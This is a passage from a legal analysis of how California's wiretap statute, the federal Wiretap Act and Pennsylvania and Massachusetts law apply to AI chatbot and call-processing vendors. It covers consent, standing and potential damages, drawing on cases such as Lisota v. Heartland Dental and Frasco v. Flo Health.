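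Doe had a better argument, based on words that Judge Breyer had not discussed. The second clause also covers anyone who attempts "to learn" the contents of a message in transit. She argued that Meta violated it by capturing the message to learn its contents later. Judge Chhabria found this plausible but rejected it, partly because her reading would make section 632, which already bans recording confidential communications, superfluous for this kind of internet message. That reason seems weak, because section 632 would still cover participants who secretly record their own conversations, whom section 631 does not reach. The rule of lenity was a stronger reason to choose the narrower reading.

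The judge reached his conclusion "without a great deal of confidence" and urged the Legislature to rewrite CIPA. He acknowledged that courts, "including probably this one," had been inconsistent. Some federal judges in California seem to think it is enough to intercept a message at almost the moment the user sends it. The shop's server would be a much weaker defense before one of those judges, because it forwards the question almost immediately.

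### What counts as contents

An AI provider can rarely argue that it received no contents, since a prompt is a message in words. The difficult cases involve website tracking. In Mikulsky's suit against Bloomingdale's, the trial judge held that session replay captured only "record" information (Mayer Brown, 2025). The Ninth Circuit disagreed, but did not explain in its short opinion which of her clicks or entries counted as contents.

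In *Eating Recovery Center*, Judge Chhabria treated the addresses of the pages Doe visited as contents because they revealed that she had researched anorexia and looked for treatment. When Doe clicked "For Me" on a self-assessment page, Meta received her answer without the question, and the judge thought the answer probably counted as contents anyway. If so, a customer who types only "yes" or "size nine" into a chat window has also sent contents, even if the provider never sees the question.

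Plaintiffs still lose if they describe the tracking too vaguely. Buchalter (2026) reports that a court dismissed the wiretap claim in a suit against Inspire and related companies because the plaintiffs had not alleged that anyone intercepted the contents of any communication. In a case described by Mondaq, the judge let wiretap claims proceed against a defendant that had allegedly recorded search terms and web form entries. A provider that logs only the time and length of each message could argue that its logs hold no contents, but this argument would not cover live processing, because the model has to process the words themselves.

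### Whether a model reads a prompt

A provider can argue that its model does not read in any ordinary sense. The model converts a question into numbers and calculates which words should come next, and no employee sees the question. Judges have held that software can hash an address or filter out sensitive data without reading, and a provider could describe its model as a more complicated program of the same sort. Lenity also helps the provider, since the legislators of 1967 gave no warning that a calculation could be a crime.

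The user has the better argument, at least under the definition in *Torres*. A model cannot reliably tell the customer whether she may return the boots unless it recognizes that she has worn them and applies the shop's policy to that fact, whereas a program can hash any text, even nonsense. Judge Breyer excused ActiveProspect because it did not appear to "analyze, summarize, or otherwise interpret" the data, and companies such as Otter and Invoca sell software that does those things. He also looked for evidence that ActiveProspect had used technology to interpret messages in transit, which suggests that a company can read messages through its software even if no employee does.

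The evidence would also differ. Gutierrez could not show that Salesforce had interpreted her messages, but a customer suing an AI provider can produce a reply that addresses what the customer wrote.

Judge Breyer asked whether ActiveProspect had "independently" tried to decipher anything, so a provider could argue that its model interprets a question only because the shop's software requests an answer. This is the tape recorder argument again, and a court that has already decided that the provider is an outsider is unlikely to accept it.

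Whether the provider read the words in transit also affects what it may do with them later. Mayer Brown concludes from *Gutierrez* and *Torres* that claims based on access after transit are not viable. That is right about the second clause, but the third clause forbids using information obtained by reading a message in transit. The provider's staff open the shop's logs a week after the customer wrote, which is too late to count as reading in transit. But if the model had already read her question in transit, she could argue that the staff were using information it obtained that way. The provider would then need a defense for the live processing before it could rely on the staff having read the logs later.

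### Messages addressed to the provider's own system

A provider may also say that it cannot intercept a message addressed to its own server, just as a person doesn't steal mail by opening a letter addressed to her. This describes the technology accurately. The shop's software composes a request and sends it to the provider's address. Both companies want it to arrive, and it goes no further than the provider's model.

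The user can answer that she intended her message for the shop, whatever address the software used, and Judge Chhabria measured transit to the *intended* recipient. Taylor's call to Domino's is an even clearer example. Judge Illston would not treat ConverseNow as a party merely because its software answered, and it would be odd if the same fact made ConverseNow the intended recipient.

Domino's may never receive the call, only an order for a pizza, which is a problem for the user's position. If a message stays in transit until it reaches its intended recipient, Taylor's words would be in transit forever. A court could avoid this result by treating them as in transit while she was on the line, as with other live calls.

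For typed messages, the provider's role in the conversation should decide whether its server counts as a destination. If the provider is only the shop's tool, a customer's question reaches the shop when it reaches the provider's server. If the provider is an outsider, reaching its server cannot count as reaching the shop, and the court has to ask whether the shop received the question before the provider did. The issue is simpler for the provider of a chatbot such as ChatGPT, because its users mean to write to it.

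### Later rulings

Since October 2025, several plaintiffs have survived motions to dismiss despite *Eating Recovery Center*. Jonathan Lynch sued the pharmacy company Express Scripts over the Meta Pixel, alleging that Meta learned the contents of his communications with the Express Scripts customer portal before Express Scripts did. In June 2026 a judge found that this allegation was enough to plead interception in transit, according to Bloomberg Government's *Express Scripts Loses Bid to Dismiss Meta Pixel Wiretap Suit* (2026). In August, another federal judge let section 631(a) claims against the retailer Wayfair proceed in a suit over six tracking tools, according to TCPAWorld's *TRACKED AND TRACED?* (2026).

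Another California federal judge refused to dismiss a wiretap claim against a laser hair removal chain that allegedly shared customers' health information with Google. Law360's *Laser Hair Removal Co. Can't Shave Google Tracking Suit* reports that the judge found it plausible that an outsider had read a customer's communications in transit.

These rulings are compatible with Judge Chhabria's because he had undisputed evidence about the 0.2 seconds, while the later judges had to assume the plaintiffs' allegations were true. A plaintiff who gets past this stage can demand the vendor's technical records and find out which company received the words first. The shoe shop's customer would struggle to make Lynch's allegation, because her browser would show the question going to the shop's server. She would have to persuade a judge that the server was only a relay.

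No appellate court has settled whether a model's processing of a prompt counts as reading it, or when a message to an assistant arrives. The Ninth Circuit's decisions in *Gutierrez* and *Mikulsky* are unpublished and do not bind other courts. The California Court of Appeal's tentative ruling in *Variety Media, LLC v. Superior Court*, from August 2026, does not answer either question because it concerned pen registers and trackers that allegedly sent visitors' IP addresses to data brokers. In February 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Privacy Suits Under California Wiretap Law Stand on Shaky Ground* reported that a solution would probably require legislation or a definitive appellate ruling. The Legislature amended CIPA in September but left section 631 unchanged.

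## Federal law and the laws of other states

Users who sue under CIPA often add a claim under the federal Wiretap Act, as Couture, Skaggs and the Otter plaintiffs did. The federal act applies nationwide and clearly covers internet messages. But it usually gives users less protection against an AI provider than CIPA does, because the deployer can consent to the provider's interception without asking the user.

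### Interception and one-party consent

Congress passed the Wiretap Act in 1968, a year after CIPA, and extended it to electronic communications in 1986. The U.S. Code's *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (2023) makes it a crime to intentionally intercept a wire, oral or electronic communication, or to procure someone else to do so. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, intercepting means acquiring the contents of a communication through an "electronic, mechanical, or other device."

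This definition is broader than the ordinary meaning of "intercept." In *Stein v. Edward-Elmhurst Health* (2026), Judge Steven Seeger of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois explained that the word means little more than "acquire," so even a person who listens to a caller has intercepted the call. So the shoe shop intercepts the question about the boots just by receiving it.

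Congress therefore had to write an exception for parties into the statute, whereas California's courts inferred theirs. The federal exception also covers anyone who has one party's prior consent. Joan Clark listened to Ribas's call because his former wife asked her to, so the federal exception would probably have protected her.

The same rule protects most AI providers. Even a provider that is a third party can lawfully intercept the messages, because the shop hired it and sends them to it. A provider that secretly trained on the chats in breach of its contract would have a weaker defense. It could still argue that the shop consented to the interception, which is all the exception requires, and that the training was a later breach of contract.

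### The crime or tort exception

One party's consent does not protect someone who intercepts a communication "for the purpose of committing any criminal or tortious act." A tort is a civil wrong, such as invasion of privacy. For example, a man who records his own phone call to blackmail the other speaker cannot rely on his own consent.

Plaintiffs use this exception against companies that would otherwise escape liability as parties to the communication. In *Stein*, two patients entered medical information in an online portal, MyChart, which allegedly sent it to Facebook. The health system that ran the portal was a party to those communications. The patients argued that it had intercepted the communications in order to disclose their information in violation of HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, and Judge Seeger let the claim proceed.

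The complaint against Granola goes further and, as Bleicher and Landis explain, treats the company's alleged violations of CIPA and other laws as enough to defeat the consent of the customer who turned the notetaker on.

That argument is circular if the only California crime is the listening. Federal law lets Granola listen with its customer's permission, while California forbids the same listening unless everyone agrees. If the California violation canceled the federal permission, the one-party rule would have no effect in any state that requires all-party consent. The argument also fits poorly with the wording of the exception, since it would require a person to listen for the purpose of listening. Even Judge Seeger, who reads the exception generously, held that the interception itself cannot be the crime or tort.

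The argument is not circular if the plaintiff can identify a later act that would be unlawful no matter how the defendant obtained the information. For example, if the health system violated HIPAA by disclosing medical records to Facebook, sending those records on paper would also have violated HIPAA.

Training is a harder case because a plaintiff could argue that the provider listened in order to violate the third clause of section 631(a), which forbids using information from an unauthorized reading. Training is a separate act from listening, but it violates that clause only because the provider lacked everyone's consent when it listened. The plaintiff would still be using California's consent rule to defeat the federal one. A law that forbade training on medical conversations, however the provider obtained them, would support the claim much better.

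Some courts have applied the crime-tort exception less strictly. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Courts Expand ECPA Wiretapping Liability Through Crime-Tort Exception* describes two California rulings, *Semien* and *Krzyzek*, that let an alleged invasion of privacy trigger the exception. Judge Illston reasoned that the defendants had allegedly intercepted communications while committing that tort. The firm prefers the contrary ruling in *Lakes v. Ubisoft* (2025), under which a defendant must have intercepted communications for the purpose of committing a tort. *Lakes* fits the statute's text better. *Semien* is easier to defend if the tort was what the defendant did with the data afterwards. Fisher Phillips' *Multi-Court Split on Website Tracking Federal Wiretapping Claims Creates Compliance Confusion* reports that the court put particular weight on data profiling.

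Courts also disagree about whether the crime-tort exception applies to defendants who only wanted to make money. The health system in *Stein* said its purpose was marketing. Judge Seeger replied that "criminal or tortious" describes the act and not the purpose, so a defendant who intends to do something unlawful can be liable even if its motive was profit. A federal court in Massachusetts had taken the opposite view in *Goulart v. Cape Cod Healthcare*, holding that the exception does not apply when a company collects browsing data for commercial purposes (Inside Class Actions' *Court Clarifies Federal Wiretap Act's Crime-Tort Exception* (2025)). But in August 2025 a California federal court refused to dismiss a wiretap claim against the shoe retailer Rack Room Shoes because it found that the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged tortious intent (National Law Review's *RACK ROOM SHOES, INC. WIRETAP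 ACT CLASS ACTION SURVIVES MOTION TO DISMISS* (2025)).

Judge Seeger described the courts as "all over the map" and asked the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois and two neighboring states, to settle the question. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, when the privacy group EPIC (2026) filed a brief supporting the patients. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Stein v. Edward-Elmhurst Health* (2026) describes a business brief urging the court to require an unlawful act separate from the interception. AI providers nearly always have a commercial purpose, so if the Seventh Circuit agrees with *Goulart*, the exception will rarely apply to them in those three states.

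One-party consent does not always end a case early, even in California. Baird Holm reports that the federal claim against Otter survived the company's motion to dismiss. The shop also has a further defense under the federal act. A federal court in Washington State held in March 2026 that users cannot sue a company under that act for "procuring" an interception (Inside Class Actions' *Court Dismisses Federal Wiretap Claim Premised on Crime-Tort Exception* (2026)), whereas section 631 punishes those who aid an eavesdropper.

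### Lisota v. Heartland Dental

Megan Lisota called her dental clinic, Tru Family Dental, several times over two years to ask about appointments. Heartland Dental handled administration and overflow calls for the clinic and had put the clinics it supported on a phone system run by RingCentral. RingCentral's AI allegedly transcribed calls as people spoke, summarized them and analyzed the speakers' tone. Heartland used the results to sort callers and find missed chances to book appointments. Its agents typically called those patients back within ten minutes.

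In *Lisota v. Heartland Dental, LLC*, Lisota sued Heartland and RingCentral under the federal act alone. Judge Lindsay Jenkins, who sits on the same federal trial court in Illinois as Judge Seeger, dismissed her claim on January 13, 2026. Jenkins relied on the definition of a device, which excludes equipment that a communication service uses "in the ordinary course of its business." An interception requires a device, so on her reading RingCentral had not intercepted anything and Heartland had not procured an interception. She did not decide whether RingCentral was a third party.

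Courts have two tests for the ordinary course of business. The defendants preferred the broad test, which covers anything a company does for a legitimate business purpose. Lisota preferred the narrow test, which requires a connection between the need to intercept and the company's ability to provide its service. Judge Jenkins found that RingCentral met even the narrow test.

Lisota argued that a phone company does not need AI analysis to connect a patient with a dentist. The judge answered that RingCentral sold more than connections. It advertised an "AI-powered business communications platform" with live transcripts and summaries, which it could not provide without listening. This is a sensible description of what Heartland bought, but it also means that a phone company can gain more freedom to listen by adding analysis to its product, even though the callers on the other end never chose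 that product.

Lisota also objected that RingCentral used calls to refine algorithms for its other products and customers. Judge Jenkins held that this training was "at minimum" incidental to providing the communication service, because RingCentral processed data partly to improve and maintain its services. She contrasted this with cases alleging that Google and Facebook scanned private messages to choose advertisements. She reasoned that improving a service is more closely connected to that service than advertising is, even if advertising pays for it.

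The distinction is convincing if RingCentral uses dental calls to learn how to transcribe such calls, but less so if it uses them to build a different product for someone else. The judge found that Lisota had not plausibly alleged that RingCentral processed the calls for reasons distinct from its communication service, but she let Lisota try again.

Lisota lost again on July 24, 2026. She argued that the defendants' position would destroy any limit on the exception, but the judge held that the facts fell "well within the one that plainly exists," according to Busch's *U.S. judge dismisses lawsuit against DSO*. *Judge dismisses AI lawsuit against Heartland Dental*, from Becker's Dental, adds that the dismissal was with prejudice, so Lisota cannot file the claim again.

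In her January opinion, Judge Jenkins also discussed who had been a party to the calls. Under Seventh Circuit precedent, anyone who takes part in a call is a party, even if the caller meant to reach someone else. If Heartland's staff answered, Heartland could consent to RingCentral's listening. If the clinic's staff answered, it would matter whether the clinic had authorized Heartland to consent for it, a question she left open. The precedent would help ConverseNow in Illinois, where a court could not reject its claim to be a party under federal law merely because Taylor had meant to call Domino's.

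### The same training clause under the capability test

A contract that lets a vendor use customers' calls to improve its AI can have opposite effects under the two statutes. In *Ambriz*, such a term counted against Google under the capability test. In *Lisota*, using the data for improvement was part of why RingCentral's listening counted as ordinary business. The extension test would not have helped RingCentral either, because the company allegedly trained its own models on the calls.

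The rulings do not conflict because they interpret different statutes. Section 631's closest equivalent to the ordinary course exception is its exemption for telephone companies and their agents, which protected Google on calls to Verizon in 2024. RingCentral might claim that exemption in California because it provides telephone service itself.

The shoe shop's provider cannot rely on *Lisota*. The ordinary course exception protects a "provider of wire or electronic communication service," meaning a service that lets users send or receive communications, and Lisota agreed that RingCentral was such a provider. A company that only runs a language model generates the replies, but the shop's website delivers them to the customer. A vendor that supplied the chat window would have a better claim to the exception. A separate federal exception for protecting a service has the same limit, so the provider's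 main federal defense is the shop's consent.

### Pennsylvania and the missing party exception

Ashley Popa put an item in her cart on the Harriet Carter Gifts website and left without buying it. NaviStone, the data broker from the Moosejaw case, had tracked her activity on the site, and she sued both companies under Pennsylvania's wiretap act. The trial court ruled for them, partly because it considered NaviStone a party to the electronic conversation. In 2022 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania, overturned that ruling, holding that the state's act has no general exception for direct parties, only a narrow one for law enforcement, according to Justia's *Popa v. Harriet Carter Gifts Inc* (2022).

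This removes the defense of being a party, so a vendor gains little by showing under the extension test that it is an extension of one.

A customer who writes to the shop presumably agrees that it may read her message, so the shop does not commit a crime by opening it. Consent therefore protects the shop in many of the cases where the party exception would in California. Mealey's *In Revised Ruling, 3rd Circuit Maintains Pa. Wiretap Law Lacks Direct Party* (2022) reports that the Third Circuit stressed the importance of consent in a revised opinion that October. The provider would need the customer's consent too, and she may not know that the provider exists.

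A provider could still argue that Pennsylvania's act does not apply because the interception happened outside the state. The trial court accepted that argument as an alternative ground, but the Third Circuit could not determine where NaviStone intercepted the communications, according to Wilson Elser's *How Buying Pet Stairs Led to a Class Action Lawsuit over Wiretapping* (2023).

Popa lost again in the trial court and appealed. In March 2026 the Third Circuit vacated that judgment too and ordered the trial court to return the case to state court, because she conceded that she had no injury that would let a federal court hear it (National Law Review's *Not Every Wiretap Claim Belongs in Federal Court* (2026)). Pennsylvania's judges can now interpret the act, and the Third Circuit's 2022 reading of it does not bind them. They may soon face the question in an AI case as well, since *Wiretapping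 class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026) reports a new class action alleging that health care providers' use of AI violates the same act.

### Massachusetts and web browsing

Massachusetts also requires more than one party's consent, but its highest court has limited the kinds of communication its wiretap act covers. In *Vita v. New England Baptist Hospital* (2024), Kathleen Vita alleged that two hospitals sent Meta and Google records of her browsing on their websites, where she had read about doctors, symptoms and medical procedures. The court ended her wiretap claims in an opinion by Justice Kafker.

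The court reasoned that the act, which dates from the 1960s, was meant to cover person-to-person communication, and that browsing a website did not clearly qualify (Inside Class Actions' *Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court Holds That Third-Party Technologies Relating to Web Browsing* (2024)). Under the rule of lenity, it resolved that doubt in the hospitals' favor. The court wrote that legislators "must say so expressly" if they want to punish the tracking of people who browse published information. It also called such tracking a "serious threat to privacy" and suggested that users might have other claims, according to Insurance Journal's *Tracking Web Users Does Not Violate Wiretap Law, Massachusetts High Court Rules* (2024).

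*Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts Orders Dismissal Of Wiretap Claim* (Maatman, Riley and colleagues, 2024) treats the decision as support for applying lenity in hundreds of similar cases across the country. Courts elsewhere may find the decision persuasive, but they do not have to follow it, and the statutes they apply differ. The federal act, for instance, expressly covers electronic communications.

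*Vita* protects an AI provider less than it protects a tracking company, because a customer who asks whether she can return her boots is sending a message, not reading a published page. But if only a model answers her, the provider could argue that the exchange is not between two people. That argument would fail once a shop employee took over the chat. Oddly, it would also mean that customers lose protection as shops replace employees with software. A court might avoid that result by treating the shop as the person on the other end, whether or not an employee typed the answer.

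### The shoe shop's provider in four jurisdictions

Suppose the shop also sells to customers in Pennsylvania and Massachusetts, and the provider handles their typed questions the same way as those from the California customers. It logs the questions for 30 days, has staff check them, and does not train on them.

| Law | Whose consent the provider needs | Likely classification | What could change the result |
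|---|---|---|---|
| Federal | The shop's or the customer's | A lawful listener, even if it is an outsider | Evidence that it intercepted chats in order to commit a separate crime or tort |
| California | Everyone's, unless it is only the shop's tool | Arguable under the extension test because of the staff's checks; probably a third party under the capability test | Deleting each message after answering would help the provider; training on the chats would hurt it |
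| Pennsylvania | Everyone's | Probably an interceptor, even if it is only the shop's tool | A finding that the interception happened elsewhere, or a state court's different reading of the act |
| Massachusetts | Everyone's, if the act covers the chat | Unsettled while only the model answers | A shop employee taking over the chat while the provider still receives the messages |

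## Consent, standing and the size of a claim

If a California court decides that the shoe shop's provider is an outsider that read the customer's question in transit, the provider can still win by showing that both the shop and the customer consented. The shop consented when it hired the provider, so the dispute is over whether the customer agreed before the provider read her question, and whether she agreed to the provider receiving her words and using them as it did.

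### Agreeing before the conversation starts

ActiveProspect's software recorded Florentino Javier as he answered questions about his medical history on an insurance form. He then clicked a button labeled "View My Quote," which meant accepting Assurance IQ's privacy policy, including consent to the recording. The trial court dismissed his suit because it found that he had consented retroactively. In May 2022 the Ninth Circuit reversed, holding that section 631(a) requires the prior consent of all parties (Allison, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2022).

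The ruling is unpublished and does not bind other courts, but its reasoning seems sound, because someone who learns about a listener only after the conversation has had no chance to keep quiet.

Many websites still get the timing of consent wrong. Rijo writes that many consent banners load vendors' code before the visitor clicks anything, and that a March 2026 complaint accuses the retailer Ace Hardware of tracking visitors before they could answer its banner. A notice in an assistant's first reply also comes too late, because the model has already processed the customer's question. A customer who agrees after her third message has probably consented to the provider reading the fourth but not the first three.

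The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether implied consent could defeat Javier's claim, according to Midpage's *Florentino Javier v. Assurance Iq, LLC*. A user gives implied consent by continuing a conversation after learning that a third party is listening. A provider that relies on implied consent needs evidence that users knew, which is much easier to produce if they had to click something.

### What the user has to agree to

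Meta lost a jury trial over consent in *Frasco v. Flo Health, Inc.* (N.D. Cal. 2025). Flo Health's period-tracking app asked every new user whether she wanted to get pregnant or just track her cycle, and when her last period had started. A Meta software kit in the app recorded the answers and sent them to Meta. Meta argued that the plaintiffs, who were Facebook users, had accepted a policy that allowed app developers to send Meta information about "how you use their services."

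Judge James Donato upheld the jury's finding that Flo's users had not consented. He asked whether a reasonable user who read Meta's policy would think she was agreeing to this particular data collection. No such user would understand "how you use their services" to include the date of her last period. Flo's own policy had also told users that it would not share such information.

Flo's promise made Meta's argument unusually weak, but a written policy can sometimes be enough to show consent. In April 2026, another judge of the same court held that users of food banks' websites had consented to an outside company receiving their information, according to Inside Class Actions' *Wiretapping Suit Meets Triple Defeat* (2026). The users had alleged that tracking code on the sites told the company they were seeking help.

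An AI provider's notice has to identify both the recipient and the use. A customer who reads that a "virtual assistant" will help her knows that software is involved but may assume it belongs to the shop. Even if she knows the provider's name and agrees to let it answer her question, she has not obviously agreed to let its staff read the question a week later, or to the further use of training on her words.

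| Form of notice | What it can establish | How it is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| "This call will be recorded" | The caller knew about a recording | She may think only the business she called will have it |
| Banner naming the AI vendor | The user knew who would receive her words | The software may start before she sees the banner, or the banner may omit a use |
| Link to a privacy policy | The user agreed to whatever the policy clearly describes | The policy may be vague, or the link too easy to miss |
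| Terms that the account holder accepted | The account holder agreed | Nobody else in the conversation did |

Judge Donato's reading of section 632 may help the woman suing SoundHound, who heard a recording notice when she called Chipotle. Meta had argued that the Flo users' answers were not confidential because they knew Flo was storing them. Donato replied that a conversation loses its confidentiality only if the parties reasonably expect someone outside the conversation to overhear or record it. On that view, a caller who expects Chipotle to keep a recording can still object to SoundHound making one.

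His reading strains the text, which refers only to an expectation that somebody may overhear or record the communication. But it fits the statute's purpose and would weaken the shoe shop's argument that a customer who can see her chat on the screen has no claim under section 632.

### People who never signed up

Terms of service give a vendor the least protection against people who never accepted them, such as Justin Brewer in the Otter case and the woman suing Granola. A vendor can require its customers to ask everyone else's permission before a meeting. But if a customer forgets, the vendor still lacks the other participants' consent and has at most a complaint against that customer.

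A meeting notetaker can get consent by posting a notice that names the vendor and waiting to transcribe until everyone has agreed. People who join late need to see the notice too. Granola's notices are optional, so consent depends on the one person who already knows about the software.

Consent is harder to obtain for email, because someone who writes to a Gmail user from another service sees no notice from Google before sending the message. Google could hardly get her consent in advance, so it would need a different defense, such as that the message had already arrived when Gemini processed it.

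The shoe shop has an easier task because every customer passes through its chat window. It could keep the typing box locked behind a notice like this one:

> [Provider's name], a separate AI company, runs our assistant. It receives what you type and keeps it for 30 days. Its staff may read some chats to check for misuse. By clicking "Start chat", you agree to this.

Locking the box until the customer agrees ensures that consent comes before the conversation, and a record of the click is evidence that the customer agreed. The notice also discloses the staff's checks. It doesn't cover training, so the shop would have to ask again if the provider's contract changed to allow it.

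### Concrete harm in federal court

A user who never consented may still be unable to sue in federal court. Article III of the US Constitution limits federal courts to actual cases and controversies, so a plaintiff needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy.

Ashley Popa, the plaintiff in the Harriet Carter case, also sued under Pennsylvania's wiretap act over a visit to a pet supply website. The site used Clarity, Microsoft's session replay software, which allegedly captured the products she pointed at and clicked on. It also captured part of her address, but masking software removed the street number and zip code. In *Popa v. Microsoft Corporation* (August 2025), Judge Jed Rakoff held for a Ninth Circuit panel that she had no standing.

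Judge Rakoff relied on *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, a 2021 case about a credit reporting company that had flagged people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The US Supreme Court let only those whose reports had gone to outside businesses recover damages. The others had suffered nothing like the harms that courts have traditionally let people sue over. Popa compared her injury to two old privacy torts, intrusion upon seclusion and public disclosure of private facts, but both require something highly offensive. Judge Rakoff thought Clarity was more like a store clerk who watches shoppers to see which aisles are popular. He also rejected her argument that breaking a privacy statute always causes a concrete injury.

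This ruling is published, unlike the Ninth Circuit's rulings in *Thomas*, *Mikulsky* and *Gutierrez*, so federal trial judges in California have to follow it. In *Ninth Circuit Dismisses “Session Replay” Lawsuit*, law professor Eric Goldman predicted that most or all of the circuit's session replay cases would fail under the ruling.

Several tracking suits have since failed for similar reasons. In June 2026 a judge dismissed Suellen Crano's suit against the travel marketing company Sojern for the second time. The data included hotel names, prices, travel dates and email addresses, according to Inside Class Actions' *California Court Dismisses Amended Complaint in Hotel Website Wiretapping Suit* (2026). Another judge dismissed a suit over Meta's Pixel on the website of California's Department of Motor Vehicles because the plaintiffs had not shown that Meta received anything personal or embarrassing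 (Law360's *Meta Beats Calif. Drivers' DMV Data Collection Suit*). The food bank plaintiffs also lacked standing, even though some alleged that the tracking code had collected details of financial hardship and disability. That ruling seems to apply *Popa* strictly, since Judge Rakoff had left open claims about sensitive medical or financial information.

The store clerk comparison fits an AI provider less well. A clerk works for the store and watches where people walk, whereas an outside provider receives what customers say. But a customer's question about returning boots reveals no more about her than Popa's interest in pet supplies revealed about Popa. If the customer explains that she needs a larger size because diabetes has damaged her feet, she has a much better argument for standing. Some users of the same chat window can therefore sue in federal court even though many others cannot.

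### What Gemini could do and what it did

In *Thele v. Google*, two Google users objected that the company had switched Gemini on by default in Gmail, Chat and Meet. Judge Noel Wise dismissed their complaint for lack of standing on July 7, 2026. The lawyer Vivian Wen writes that the users had listed financial, medical and employment information that Gemini "could have" gleaned from their accounts but had not identified anything it actually accessed. According to Reuters' *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026), they also had not noticed any sign that Gemini was using their data, such as targeted advertisements or personalized suggestions.

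Judge Wise also held that the plaintiffs could not seek an injunction, because they could end any future risk by turning the feature off. That reasoning works for account holders, but a person who writes to a Gmail user cannot turn the feature off, so a court would have to treat her request for an injunction differently. Bleicher and Landis report that the plaintiffs have since amended their complaint.

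Google's ability to use callers' words was enough to make it a possible third party in *Ambriz*, but an ability to access data was not enough for standing in *Thele*. Caroline Aiello argues in *The Collapse of Capability Theory* that *Popa* and *Ambriz* set incompatible standards. She writes that if capability alone cannot satisfy Article III, the capability test becomes unenforceable in federal court.

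This overstates the conflict, because the capability test decides whether the listener is an outsider, while the injury is the listening itself, which Ambriz said had happened on his own calls. The plaintiffs in *Thele* failed because they had not shown that Gemini had handled their messages at all. A customer who receives a relevant answer from the shop's assistant can show that the model processed her question. Her difficulty in federal court would be showing that what she typed was private enough to satisfy *Popa*.

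### Why plaintiffs file in state court

Article III's standing requirement does not apply to state courts, and CIPA does not require actual damages. A user who only asked an ordinary question about boots therefore has a better chance of being heard in a California court than in federal court, which is probably why Thompson sued SoundHound there.

A defendant can sometimes move such a case to federal court, but it must then show that the court has jurisdiction, which includes showing that the plaintiff was injured. This makes it hard for the defendant to argue that she was not injured. If the federal court finds no standing, it usually sends the case back to state court, as happened with Popa's suit against Harriet Carter. *Popa v. Microsoft* therefore protects AI providers less than the number of dismissals suggests. It may also bring more chatbot cases before California's appellate judges,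 who could choose between the extension test and the capability test.

### What the shoe shop could owe

Ten thousand Californians use the shop's assistant each year. If each has one claim worth $5,000, the total is $50 million. The estimate starts with one year's users because CIPA has a one-year limit on suing. The total is large for a shop whose customers had no quantifiable losses, but it depends on several assumptions.

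The size of a claim depends partly on what counts as a violation. The table below assumes that each customer has two conversations a year and sends five messages in each. It then varies the number of people who can recover, counting one violation per person.

| Assumption | Number of violations | Total |
|---|---|---|
| One violation per user | 10,000 | $50 million |
| One violation per conversation | 20,000 | $100 million |
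| One violation per message | 100,000 | $500 million |
| An arbitration clause removes 8,000 users from the class | 2,000 | $10 million |
| A federal court finds that only 500 users have standing | 500 | $2.5 million |
| No class, and 20 users sue separately | 20 | $100,000 |

Counting every message would punish the shop more for a talkative customer than for an additional victim. A judge would probably look for a way to avoid a half-billion-dollar total. The Flo plaintiffs asked for $5,000 per class member, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Wants to Dodge Billions in Damages in Flo App Privacy Case* (2025).

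An arbitration clause sends a dispute to a private arbitrator and usually bars class actions. The 8,000 users in the table would keep their claims, but each would have to pursue $5,000 alone. If 5 percent did so and won, the shop would owe them $2 million on top of the $10 million for the remaining class. The clause works only if users agreed to it, which raises the same problem as consent to listening. Someone who opens a chat window without creating an account may never have accepted the shop's terms. The provider is in an even weaker position because the agreement is between the customer and the shop.

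Class certification makes the largest difference to the size of a claim. A judge certifies a class if, among other things, the questions its members share outweigh the individual ones. Meta argued that each Flo user's expectations and consent would need a separate inquiry. Judge Donato rejected this because every user had seen the same kinds of privacy statements and gone through the same survey. The shoe shop's customers also see identical screens, so a court could decide the question of consent for all 10,000 together. The shop's exposure to the whole class would then depend on how clear its notice was.

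A court can certify a class that isn't nationwide. The judge in the food bank case thought the proposed nationwide class was too broad, and Judge Donato limited the CIPA claim to Californians. In November 2026 another group of plaintiffs won certification of four classes of Facebook users over health information that Meta allegedly collected from medical providers' websites (Law360's *Meta Users Win Class Cert. In Pixel Healthcare Data Suit*).

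### The Flo Health verdict

In August 2025 the *Flo Health* jury took about three hours to find that Meta had violated section 632. Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s Health Privacy Trial Loss Spotlights Power of Wiretapping* described the case as the only privacy suit against a large technology company to have reached a jury. Judge Donato had refused to certify the section 631 claim, so the verdict did not depend on either test for third parties. It concerned the recording of confidential answers about reproductive health, and most chats with a shoe shop contain nothing similar.

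Meta's position was close to an AI provider's because its code ran inside another company's product. Meta pointed out that its contract forbade Flo to send health information. Judge Donato held that the jury could reject that defense because there was evidence that Meta knew it was receiving such data and did not stop receiving it until after the period covered by the suit. A provider that forbids deployers to send it medical conversations but processes them anyway would face the same argument.

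Meta also asked Judge Donato for the discretion that judges have under the federal Wiretap Act to decide whether damages are appropriate. He found no such discretion in CIPA, which he read as requiring an award of $5,000 for a violation.

The total therefore depends on the number of people. In September 2025 the plaintiffs' lawyer estimated there could be 1.6 million claimants, according to Bloomberg Law's *Flo Privacy Suit May Cost Meta Billions as Judge Backs Users* (2025). At $5,000 each, that comes to $8 billion, which the judge indicated would be constitutional. But Dinzeo's *Meta faces $8bn in damages exposure following US privacy trial verdict* (2025) noted that what Meta actually pays would depend on the size of the class and how many women file claims. Swift's *Google, Flo privacy settlement 'seems fine'* (2025) reported that in December the judge pressed both sides to identify as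 many class members as possible.

By August 2026 the estimate had fallen to $6 billion (Dinzeo and Swift, 2026, *Meta’s litigation bill mounts; next legal hit could reach $6 billion*). In October, Rijo gave the proposed judgment as $1.1 billion, enough to pay about 220,000 people $5,000 each. The same proportion of the shoe shop's $50 million would be about $7 million. Grande (2025) reported in *Meta Set To Appeal Flo Privacy Verdict As Users Seek Billions* that Meta was already preparing an appeal in September 2025.

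The companies that settled agreed to pay a combined total of about a twentieth of the proposed judgment against Meta. Google and Flo agreed to pay $56 million between them, and the analytics company Flurry settled separately. In October 2026 the judge said he would approve settlements totaling $59.5 million, according to Law360's *Judge 'Put Off' By Atty Fee Bid In $59.5M Menstrual App Deal*. Google had allegedly received the same kind of information as Meta, through its own software kit.

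## Data protection, privilege and search law

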